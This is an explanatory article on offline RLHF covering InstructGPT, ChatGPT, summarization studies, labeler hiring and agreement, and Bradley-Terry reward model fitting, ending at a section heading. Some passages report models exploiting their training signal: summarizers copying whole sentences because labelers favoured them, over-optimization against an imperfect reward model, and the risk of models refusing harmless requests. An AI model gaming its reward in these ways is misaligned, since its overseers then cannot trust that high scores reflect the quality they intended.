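# Offline RLHF: Training a Language Model on a Fixed Set of Human Comparisons

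## What offline RLHF is and where it came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. In its best-known use, people read two or more answers that a language model has written to the same request and mark which is better. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, on these choices to score any answer. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. In offline RLHF, people make all their comparisons before this last stage begins. The reward model then stays frozen while the language model trains against it for a set number of updates.

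The best-documented case is InstructGPT, a family of models from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built them. The company used the same methods for ChatGPT later that year.

### What people's judgments add

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by drawing one token, appending it and repeating. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

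π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A language model gives an answer a probability equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions is called a policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treated the language model as a policy. The prompt is the situation, the answer is the action, and training moves probability from some answers to others.

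Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. On a web page, for example, a question may well be followed by five more questions rather than an answer. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the developers train the model to predict those answers. The result is called the supervised model.

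*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) described the limits of training a model to imitate human-written summaries. The training objective does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones, so it can penalize an invented fact no more than a harmless synonym. It also rewards the model for giving some probability to everything the human writers produced, including their poor work. And the model learns only to continue human text, but in use it must continue its own text, including any mistakes it has made.

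Training toward a formula for a good answer is an alternative, but such a formula is hard to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. It is unclear how to express the goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behavior that satisfies the formula but not the person. Summarization already had such a formula, ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE scores matched the preferences of their hired labelers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from their supervised models. On pairs from a model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

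People can often judge behavior that they can neither specify nor perform. Christiano and colleagues used 900 human judgments to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, without a formula for a backflip or a demonstration of one.

People are asked to pick the better of two answers, rather than score each out of ten, mainly because they can do it more reliably. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler and colleagues also had trouble getting consistent scores in early experiments, and found that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. Comparisons don't always improve the reward model, however. In Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores, but neither approach was consistently better across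 their Atari games.

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to change the policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This step doesn't require human-written answers, so the policy can become better than the examples it learned from. Labelers preferred the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' trained models to the human-written summaries that had served as demonstrations.

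The reward model also reduces the amount of human labeling needed. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million episodes per policy. Each episode consisted of one prompt, one sampled answer and its reward. Their largest summarization runs used 60,000 human labels. Without a reward model, people would have had to judge all two million answers.

### One prompt through the pipeline

In a short Reddit post reproduced by Stiennon and colleagues, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, which is tomorrow. He is nervous and excited, and he plans to pick the girl up and cycle with her to the beach. The task is to summarize the post in fewer than 48 tokens. For illustration, the same post goes through all three steps here, although a real pipeline may use different prompts for each.

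**Supervised fine-tuning.** The man has written a summary of his own post. The developers train the pretrained model on a fixed set of many thousands of human-written summaries, including this one, adjusting its parameters to predict each summary token by token. Stiennon and colleagues' supervised model summarized the post as a request for advice on what to bring and do on a date with a girl the writer met a few days ago. The summary is serviceable but leaves out the bicycles and the fact that this is his first date.

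**Fitting the reward model.** The supervised model, now frozen, writes several summaries of the post. A labeler reads the post and two of the summaries and marks the better one, which makes one comparison. After collecting enough comparisons, the developers copy the supervised model and replace the copy's last layer with one that outputs a single number. They train this copy, the reward model, until the summaries labelers preferred tend to get higher scores. The difference between two scores is the predicted log odds that a labeler would prefer the first summary to the second. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73%.

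**Reinforcement learning.** The reward model is now frozen too, and the labelers' work is over. The policy starts as another copy of the supervised model. It receives only the post and samples a new summary, which no labeler has read. The reward model scores the summary, and the training program subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of an unchanged reference copy of the supervised model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the result to adjust the policy's parameters slightly. The next time the post comes up, the policy may write a different summary, and the reward model scores that as well. The summary that Stiennon and colleagues printed from their trained model includes the first date, the cycling, the request for tips and the nerves.

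In offline RLHF, only the human labels are fixed. During the reinforcement learning step, the policy generates new answers, which change as the policy changes. Ouyang and colleagues used a dataset of only prompts for this step, "without any human labels".

### Three meanings of "offline"

Researchers use the word for at least three different arrangements, and a reader who moves between papers can easily mistake one for another.

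Ziegler and colleagues used "offline" to describe the source of the labels. In their offline runs, labelers judged only answers from the original language model. In their online runs, labelers kept judging the current policy's answers during reinforcement learning, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. Recent work keeps this sense. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formally requires that prompts come from a fixed source, that people label answers from the starting policy, and that the reward model fitted afterwards has no influence on any of these data. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines offline RLHF the same way. In the paper's offline runs, the current policy still generates a new pair of answers to each prompt, but the reward model is already trained and its parameters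 no longer change.

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, a group that overlaps heavily with Ziegler's, used "offline" to mean something else. They wrote that they had moved "entirely to the offline setting", in which they alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to labelers and retraining their models on everything collected so far. Those batches included answers from the current policy, so earlier training influenced later labels. Ziegler and colleagues had already called this "batched" data collection, and Asghari and colleagues call it "periodic". Batched RLHF is the clearer name. Within each round, once the reward model is frozen, it runs just as offline RLHF does.

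The term "offline" applies most literally to direct preference training, where the policy generates no answers during training. These methods train the policy directly on the stored comparisons, without a separate reward model. They raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the supervised model as the reference point. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls an "offline alignment algorithm". DPO can use answers from any source, including another model.

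Compared with DPO, the reinforcement learning step of offline RLHF looks like an online method, and some authors call it one. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes standard RLHF as fitting a reward model to offline human preferences and then optimizing the language model by "online RL". Both terms apply because "offline" describes the human labels, which are fixed, while "online" describes the answers, which the model generates as it trains.

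| Arrangement | Answers that people compare | Reward model during policy training | Does the policy sample new answers in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Usually the supervised model's, all before reinforcement learning | Frozen | Yes |
| Batched RLHF | The latest policy's, before each round | Frozen within a round, refitted between rounds | Yes |
| Online RLHF | The current policy's, throughout training | Refitted or adjusted as labels arrive | Yes |
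| Direct preference training, basic form | Any model's, all before training | None | No |

### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Offline RLHF grew out of an online method. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. While the agent acted and learned from predicted rewards, people compared clips of its behavior one to two seconds long, and the reward model trained on their latest choices. The team also tried collecting all the labels at the start, but got poor results. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless volleys. They concluded that human feedback in general has to be intertwined with reinforcement learning, which is at odds with offline RLHF's use of a fixed set of comparisons.

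Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained it on two tasks that involved continuing a story in a given style and two that involved summarizing. On the style tasks, labels collected before training worked about as well as labels collected during it, but on summarization they worked worse. However, the online system was hard to build and debug, and bad labeling often went unnoticed until a run was over, so the team planned to collect labels in batches in future.

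Stiennon and colleagues did this with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for summaries from a supervised model ten times as large.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues extended the same steps from single tasks to the whole range of requests that customers typed into a public test page for OpenAI's models. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

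*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) counts both InstructGPT and the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues as offline RLHF, which it describes as having annotators rank answers from the supervised model. That description does not match the work of Stiennon and colleagues, who also used summaries from the current policy, the original human summaries and various baselines.

InstructGPT can fairly be described as offline RLHF, although it doesn't meet the strict condition that no fitted model influences the data. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that most of their comparisons came from supervised models and some from policies already trained with PPO, and that the reward-model and reinforcement learning steps "can be iterated continuously". An earlier reward model had shaped those PPO policies and therefore influenced the data. But the reinforcement learning itself ran against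 a finished reward model and needed no new labels.

ChatGPT fits the strict definition less closely. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its announcement of 30 November 2022 that it had used the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with the help of suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue form. To get comparisons, it took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked a model-written message at random, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then trained the model with PPO and "performed several iterations of this process". OpenAI did not say how many iterations it ran or how many comparisons it collected in each. The process was probably batched RLHF, in which case each round on its own was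 an offline run. OpenAI also attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to its trainers' preference for longer answers and partly to "well-known over-optimization issues", the effect of training too hard against an imperfect reward model.

As of 2026, RLHF and DPO remain the two dominant ways of fitting language models to human preferences, according to He and colleagues. Developers may skip RLHF when a program can check every answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) justifies this choice on the grounds that errors in a reward model could drown out the training signal. By contrast, the final model in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, came from an RLHF stage that used an existing public reward model and no new human labels.

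## Collecting the comparisons

A team that runs batched or online RLHF can notice that its policy handles some kind of request badly and send labelers more requests of that kind. A team that runs offline RLHF usually discovers this after training, and then has to collect more comparisons, refit the reward model and repeat the run. So it has to anticipate which requests and answers will come up, and which judgments will be difficult.

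### Choosing the prompts

The reward model for InstructGPT trained on comparisons for 33,207 prompts. Labelers wrote 6,623 of these, and customers typed the other 26,584 into OpenAI's public test page. Labelers had to write the first prompts because customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, which only continued text. The labelers invented tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts for uses that customers had described when applying for access. Ouyang and colleagues trained a first supervised model on this material, released it in early 2021, and collected the prompts that customers sent to it.

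They then cleaned the collection by removing prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, taking at most about 200 from any one user, and filtering personal information out of the training prompts. They split the data by user, so no user with prompts in the training set had any in the validation or test sets. (The paper's appendix describes the split as by organization.) A customer who builds an application may send almost the same prompt hundreds of times, so a random split would put near-copies on both sides and make the reward model look better than it is. The validation set held 17,887 prompts, about a third of the total. In an offline run, the human judgments on these held-out prompts are the main evidence on whether the reward model works, and no more are collected during training.

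Open-ended writing made up 45.6% of the customers' prompts, open questions 12.4% and brainstorming 11.2%. More than 96% of the dataset was in English. The prompts for reinforcement learning had a similar mix of uses. This matters because a frozen reward model can't learn about a kind of request that first appears at that stage.

Some gaps in the prompts led to mistakes in the finished model. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training prompts included too few false premises, and they expected that deliberately collecting prompts on which the model fails would help a lot. With a fixed dataset, someone has to think of such prompts before training starts.

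A fixed set of comparisons can cover a narrow task more easily than a broad one. Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit posts that came from forums a general reader could follow and whose writers had summarized them in 24 to 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts, and the task for each was to write a summary.

### Choosing the models and the temperature

InstructGPT's labelers mostly compared answers from supervised models, and these resemble the policy's answers at the start of reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, calls such comparisons "on-policy", meaning that the answers come from the model about to be trained or from closely related models. Models differ in wording and layout, and the reward model must learn to tell apart the answers that this particular policy gives. Lambert treats on-policy data as an important working assumption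 and cites research in its favor, but also says that the need for it is "not well documented".

In an offline run, the supervised model's answers are fully on-policy only at the first update, so collecting a wider range of answers gives some protection as the policy changes. Stiennon and colleagues trained their first reward model on 10,790 comparisons, all collected before they had trained any policy with reinforcement learning. About half compared a supervised model's summary with the one written by the post's author, and the other half compared two summaries from the supervised model. The human summaries exposed the reward model to text that the supervised model might never have produced.

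Their final dataset of 64,832 comparisons was more varied. By their published counts, about 28,000 included a human summary, and about 14,700 included at least one summary from a policy trained with PPO. Others came from best-of-N sampling, in which a supervised model writes N summaries (up to 512 here) and an earlier reward model picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-N shows labelers the kind of answer a reward model favors and doesn't require training a policy. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for the mix and thought a simpler mix would probably have worked as well.

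The sampling temperature controls how much the answers vary. A language model computes a score z for each possible next token, and the sampling program divides the scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If only two tokens are possible and the first scores one point higher, the program picks the first 73% of the time at temperature T = 1, about 81% at T = 0.7, and about 88% at T = 0.5. This share approaches 100% as T approaches zero. Low temperatures therefore produce answers so similar that comparing them yields little information, while high temperatures produce more variety and more mistakes.

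Ziegler and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 for story continuations and Reddit posts and 0.5 for news articles. They built the division of the logits by the temperature into the policy, so reinforcement learning began with the same distribution of answers that labelers had seen. Ouyang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 during reinforcement learning. If a team collects comparisons at a low temperature and then trains at 1, the reward model will score more varied answers than the labelers judged.

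Similar answers are also harder to judge. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, agreement between labelers and researchers was highest, at about 85%, when the most proficient labelers compared a supervised model's summary with a human one. It fell to about 65% when the least proficient labelers compared two high-temperature summaries from the same trained policy. A dataset of only easy pairs would have cleaner labels, but reinforcement learning uses the reward model on hard pairs, to score one policy's answers against each other.

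### Choosing how many answers to show

A labeler has to read the prompt before judging any answer, so showing several answers at once yields more comparisons per reading. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A full ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 training prompts therefore yielded between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, including ties, which the team dropped before training.

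The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses provide less information than 36 separate judgments. A labeler who puts A above B and B above C has already implied that A ranks above C, and one who misreads the prompt may get all 36 pairs wrong. Because pairs from the same prompt are so closely related, Ouyang and colleagues had to process them together to keep the reward model from overfitting. With a fixed budget, longer rankings also leave less time for new prompts, which are the only way to widen the range of requests in the dataset.

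Other ways of collecting preferences give more or less information. Ziegler and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four answers, which gives three pairs but doesn't rank the other three answers. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes the same limit in Community, a dataset where users choose their favorite of four answers. In another dataset, PRISM, users score every answer from 1 to 100, which ranks the answers and indicates how far apart they are.

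Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers two summaries at a time and asked them to rate their confidence in which was better on a nine-point scale. Lambert notes that teams often collect such ratings but reduce them to a simple choice when training the reward model. Still, recording the ratings takes little extra effort, and nobody can reconstruct them later.

### Hiring and instructing the labelers

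OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Candidates were screened on how often they agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, with a rough cutoff of 75%. They also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded out of seven, with a rough cutoff of six. Finally, they said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive text about.

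Ouyang and colleagues kept the team of labelers small to stay in close contact with it, and acknowledged that it did not represent the people who would use the models. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. A second group of labelers, who had not produced training data or taken a screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. This is some evidence that the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 people, although both groups came from the same two suppliers.

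The labelers had not sent the prompts themselves, so they had to guess what the senders wanted. They skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear. Letting users judge answers to their own prompts avoids the guesswork, but they may favor answers that flatter or agree with them. Lambert lists the choice between labelers and users as an open question.

Stiennon and colleagues developed their labeling instructions in a way that suits a fixed dataset well. They first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers to do the same, and discussed the disagreements. They wrote instructions for a larger group only after these discussions. The instructions listed the qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and included worked examples. The InstructGPT instructions, by contrast, changed during the project. In a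 fixed dataset, such changes mean that early and late labels follow different rules unless someone relabels the early ones.

### Checking the labels

The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, which OpenAI had not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. Agreement alone is therefore a poor measure of quality, since labelers can agree because they take the same shortcut.

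Stiennon and colleagues instead compared labelers' judgments with researchers'. On summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, where they had the most data, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margins of error. For the whole training set, which included harder pairs, they estimated labeler-researcher agreement at 73%.

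Close contact with the labelers helped to achieve this. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some of these they were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. They paid labelers by the hour rather than by the comparison. The researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls. Before seeing a post, labelers wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post.

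Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool so the team could compare labelers. Most batches also included pairs of supervised-model and human-written summaries, which the team used to check whether labelers' standards shifted over the months, and the standards stayed roughly constant.

A team with a fixed budget can collect many comparisons once each or fewer comparisons several times. Stiennon and colleagues found that, in a subset with enough repeated labels, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. They still collected mostly single labels to get more comparisons, and the InstructGPT team did the same to save money. Stiennon and colleagues also found that discarding doubtful labels generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the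 others but still better than none, and excluding workers with poorer agreement did not help.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made the opposite choice in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. Three to five people judged each pair, and each wrote a sentence or two of justification. The team kept the three most similar judgments and discarded the pair if even those were too far apart. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They calculated this after removing the disagreements, so it describes the cleaned dataset and can't be compared with the 70-odd percent for the OpenAI projects.

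Fixed collection makes checking easier in one respect, because nobody is waiting for the labels. Ziegler and colleagues expected to need labels during training and asked for fast turnaround even in their offline experiments. A team that collects everything first can instead inspect a pilot batch, correct the instructions and relabel before training starts.

### When labelers agree on the wrong thing

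Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Errors that most labelers share do not, and the policy learns them.

Ziegler and colleagues told labelers to prefer summaries that were useful, accurate and understandable on their own, and to mark down any that contained information not in the text. They did not ask labelers to mark down copying. A model can easily be accurate by copying sentences, and labelers can quickly judge accuracy by checking for copied ones. The resulting models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

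The labelers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. The researchers concluded that the labelers had judged a different kind of quality from the one the researchers had in mind. Low agreement on the Reddit labels was a warning sign. Two people choosing at random from four summaries would pick the same one 25% of the time. A researcher and a labeler did so only 38% of the time according to the paper's appendix (46% according to the main text), while two researchers did so about 60% of the time.

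Copying did help accuracy. The researchers found that 26 of 30 summaries copied from Reddit posts were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a supervised model that paraphrased.

These models came from the online runs, so fresh labels did not prevent the problem. More judgments under the same instructions only reinforced it. It would have helped if the researchers had read the preferred summaries early, and a team with a fixed dataset can do that before training.

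Ouyang and colleagues deliberately had InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness to the user first in the training comparisons, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The evaluation instructions made an exception for an answer that was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice. The researchers wrote that the evaluation criteria were the ones they really cared about, but training on them would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request. That decision depends on the application, and training the model to refuse risks making it refuse harmless requests, so they left the problem for later work.

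As a result, the reward model learned from judgments made by one standard, and people then assessed the policy by another. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps their models' greatest limitation was that the models usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. Changing the order of priorities requires new judgments, because each label in a fixed dataset records only which answer won under the original rules.

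Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspected that this unintentionally taught InstructGPT to hedge. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately.

### Public datasets and AI labels

Commissioning comparisons is expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. Such a contract might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The first deliveries mainly help sort out the task, and the buyer can expect to throw away more of the early data than the late data. Many newer teams use public datasets, existing reward models or AI labels instead.

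HelpSteer3-Preference is among the largest recent public collections of human comparisons made for training. It has 40,476 pairs, of which 46% involve general requests and the rest cover science, programming and languages other than English. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged science needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the web but not use language models.

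The answers came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so for most teams the data is not on-policy. A reward model built from it is trained on a wide range of answers, but perhaps none like those of the team's own policy. A team can partly correct for this by adding a smaller set of comparisons between answers from its own supervised model and testing the reward model on them.

Other collections rely on the public. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes Arena Human Preference 140K, which contains users' choices between models, collected from April to July 2025. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists recent datasets whose labels come from one person, a majority vote, people working with an AI, or the number of upvotes on a social media reply.

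There is particular reason to doubt comparisons inferred from upvotes. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three models on comparisons inferred from Reddit scores, and each performed worse at some budgets than it had before this training. Reddit users also reward jokes and early, visible comments, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers.

AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. A language model reads the prompt and two answers and picks the better one. UltraFeedback and Nectar, two public datasets from 2023, used GPT-4 for this. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4 picked the right answer only 86% of the time on a standard test of reward models, and that it favors its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. Later models may judge better, but the reward model still learns any consistent errors in an AI labeler's choices,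 just as it learns the errors human labelers share.

Banerjee and colleagues tested human comparisons against AI-generated ones at equal cost. They estimated $1.30 for a human comparison and between one and two cents for an AI-generated one, including the conversation and both answers. For $1,000, a team could buy 769 human comparisons or roughly 98,000 AI-generated ones on general helpfulness. The AI data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then the gains leveled off. On helpfulness, human data from HelpSteer3 overtook the AI data only at $13,000, and for only two of the three models. On summarization, human data from Stiennon and colleagues never caught up with the AI data.

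The experiment is weaker evidence about offline RLHF than its figures suggest. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained with DPO rather than against a reward model, and another language model judged the results. The datasets also differed in their answers as well as their labels. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers, and those in the AI dataset came from a much newer model than the summaries Stiennon and colleagues had collected in 2020. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from better answers rather than better labels. A fairer test for an offline pipeline would have people and an AI label the same answers from the team's own supervised model.

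Some teams use AI to filter human data. In *RightDiff* (2026), a large model re-judges pairs from public datasets, and the researchers discard its analysis of a pair when its choice contradicts the original label. This removes some mistakes, but it can also remove cases where people see something the model misses. Stiennon and colleagues had trouble with filtering, which is a reason to train one reward model with the disputed pairs and one without, and to compare them on unfiltered human judgments.

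## Fitting and testing the reward model

Nobody corrects the reward model once it is frozen, so the team has to use comparisons held out from training to find its faults before reinforcement learning starts.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a way of analyzing paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every item a positive strength and assumes that A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. A reward model's score r can be negative, so exp(r) serves as the strength:

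P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves an expression that depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the parameters that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, this means minimizing the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

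loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeler picks A is 0.731. If the labeler picks A, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the labeler picks B, it is −log 0.269 = 1.313. A model that gave all answers the same score would have a loss of 0.693 on every pair, so a useful reward model must have an average loss below that.

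Each comparison pushes the gap toward the labeler's choice, with a force equal to the probability the model had given to the other choice. In the example, a vote for A widens the gap with a force of 0.269, and a vote for B narrows it with a force of 0.731. If 73.1% of labelers vote for A, the pushes cancel out and the gap stays at 1. If 75% vote for A, the gap settles at log 3, or about 1.10, so the gap between two scores can serve as an estimate of the log odds.

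Most pairs have only one label, however, so each looks unanimous on its own. The reward model learns sensible odds from what many similar pairs have in common. If it starts to memorize individual answers, there are no opposing labels to limit the gaps between scores, so the gaps keep growing.

Giving each answer a single score also hides some disagreements between labelers. If half of them strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones, the best fit gives short and long answers the same score, as it would if no labeler cared about length.

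The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the predicted probabilities and the loss unchanged, so the data doesn't determine whether a score of 2 for a poem is better than a score of 1 for tax advice. Stiennon and colleagues compared scores across prompts when they checked the human summaries they had filtered out of their dataset. These scored over 0.5 lower on average than the ones they kept, which they took as a sign of poorer quality. They may well be right, but the summaries were of different posts, and the loss doesn't guarantee that their scores are comparable.

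The overall level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so teams fix it before reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues added a constant to InstructGPT's reward model so that the labelers' own example answers scored zero on average, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with human-written summaries. This makes training curves easier to read, because an average above zero means, roughly, that the policy's answers score higher than the human examples. It doesn't change which answers the policy should favor, since every score moves by the same amount.

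The loss does determine the spread of the scores. Doubling every score in the example would raise the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response from 73% to 88%. A wider spread also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward during reinforcement learning.

### Training settings

Ouyang and colleagues trained one reward model with 6 billion parameters and used it for policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable, which made them a poor starting point for the value function, the network PPO uses to predict an answer's reward before the answer is finished. They would also have greatly increased the compute that PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies.

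The main text of the InstructGPT paper describes the reward model as starting from the supervised model. According to the appendix, the final reward model instead started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets, "mostly for historical reasons", and starting from GPT-3 or the supervised model gave similar results.

| Setting | InstructGPT | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
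| Reward model size | 6 billion parameters for all policies | Same size as the policy (1.3 or 6.7 billion) |
| Passes over the data | One | One |
| Batch size | 64 prompts, up to 2,304 pairs | 64 |
| Peak learning rate | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ (1.3 billion), 5 × 10⁻⁶ (6.7 billion) |

At 64 prompts per batch, one pass over InstructGPT's 33,207 training prompts takes about 520 updates. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but with more than one pass, the reward model quickly overfitted and its validation loss got visibly worse.

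Shuffling the pairs caused the reward model to overfit within a single pass over the data. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer belongs to eight pairs. If the training program mixes pairs from all prompts, those eight usually land in different batches, and the model trains on the same answer in up to eight separate updates. It can then memorize the answer, much as it could over eight passes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore put all pairs from a prompt into the same batch, so each answer contributed to just one update. This greatly improved accuracy and loss on the validation set. It also saved computing time, because the network processed each of the nine answers only once to calculate the losses for all 36 pairs.

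A single pass over the data is a sensible default. For *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models and picked the best for each of 18 combinations of starting model and dataset. Eight of those 18 had trained for two passes, and the extra pass did not in itself harm the policies later trained against such models. A team can use the validation loss to choose the number of passes.

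Stiennon and colleagues found that the reward model also depended on chance, through the order of the data and the random starting values of the last layer. They trained with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the reward model that did best on validation comparisons in which the labeler had been confident.

### What an accuracy of 72% means

A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer the labeler chose. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Accuracy was 72.4% (±0.4) for labelers whose other judgments were in the training data and 69.6% (±0.9) for those in the group left out. (The paper's appendix swaps these two figures, probably by mistake.) The drop of about three points suggests that the reward model had learned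 mostly shared preferences. But all the labelers had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the test doesn't measure how well the model predicts the public's preferences.

The InstructGPT reward model's accuracy of 72.4% may be close to the best possible, because InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. No reward model can match every label when labelers disagree, so the highest achievable accuracy comes from predicting the majority's choice on every pair. This ceiling depends on how the disagreement is distributed. If labelers split evenly on some pairs and were unanimous on the rest, the ceiling would be 72.6%. If they split in the same proportion on every pair, about 84 to 16, it would be 84%. The reward model was therefore between 0.2 and about 11 points short of the ceiling. To narrow that range, a team needs several labels per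 pair on at least part of the test set.

Stiennon and colleagues had more than one person label some of the comparisons. On pairs of summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, their larger reward model agreed with a labeler 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than another labeler did (68.6%). The combined vote of several other labelers agreed 74.4% of the time, so the reward model still had room to improve.

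Accuracy also depends on which answers are in the test set. The same reward model agreed with labelers only 62.3% of the time on pairs of summaries from the policy after reinforcement learning, and this lower accuracy is the more relevant one for reinforcement learning. These pairs were harder for people too, who agreed with each other about 60% of the time, with a margin of error of six points.

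### More comparisons or a larger model

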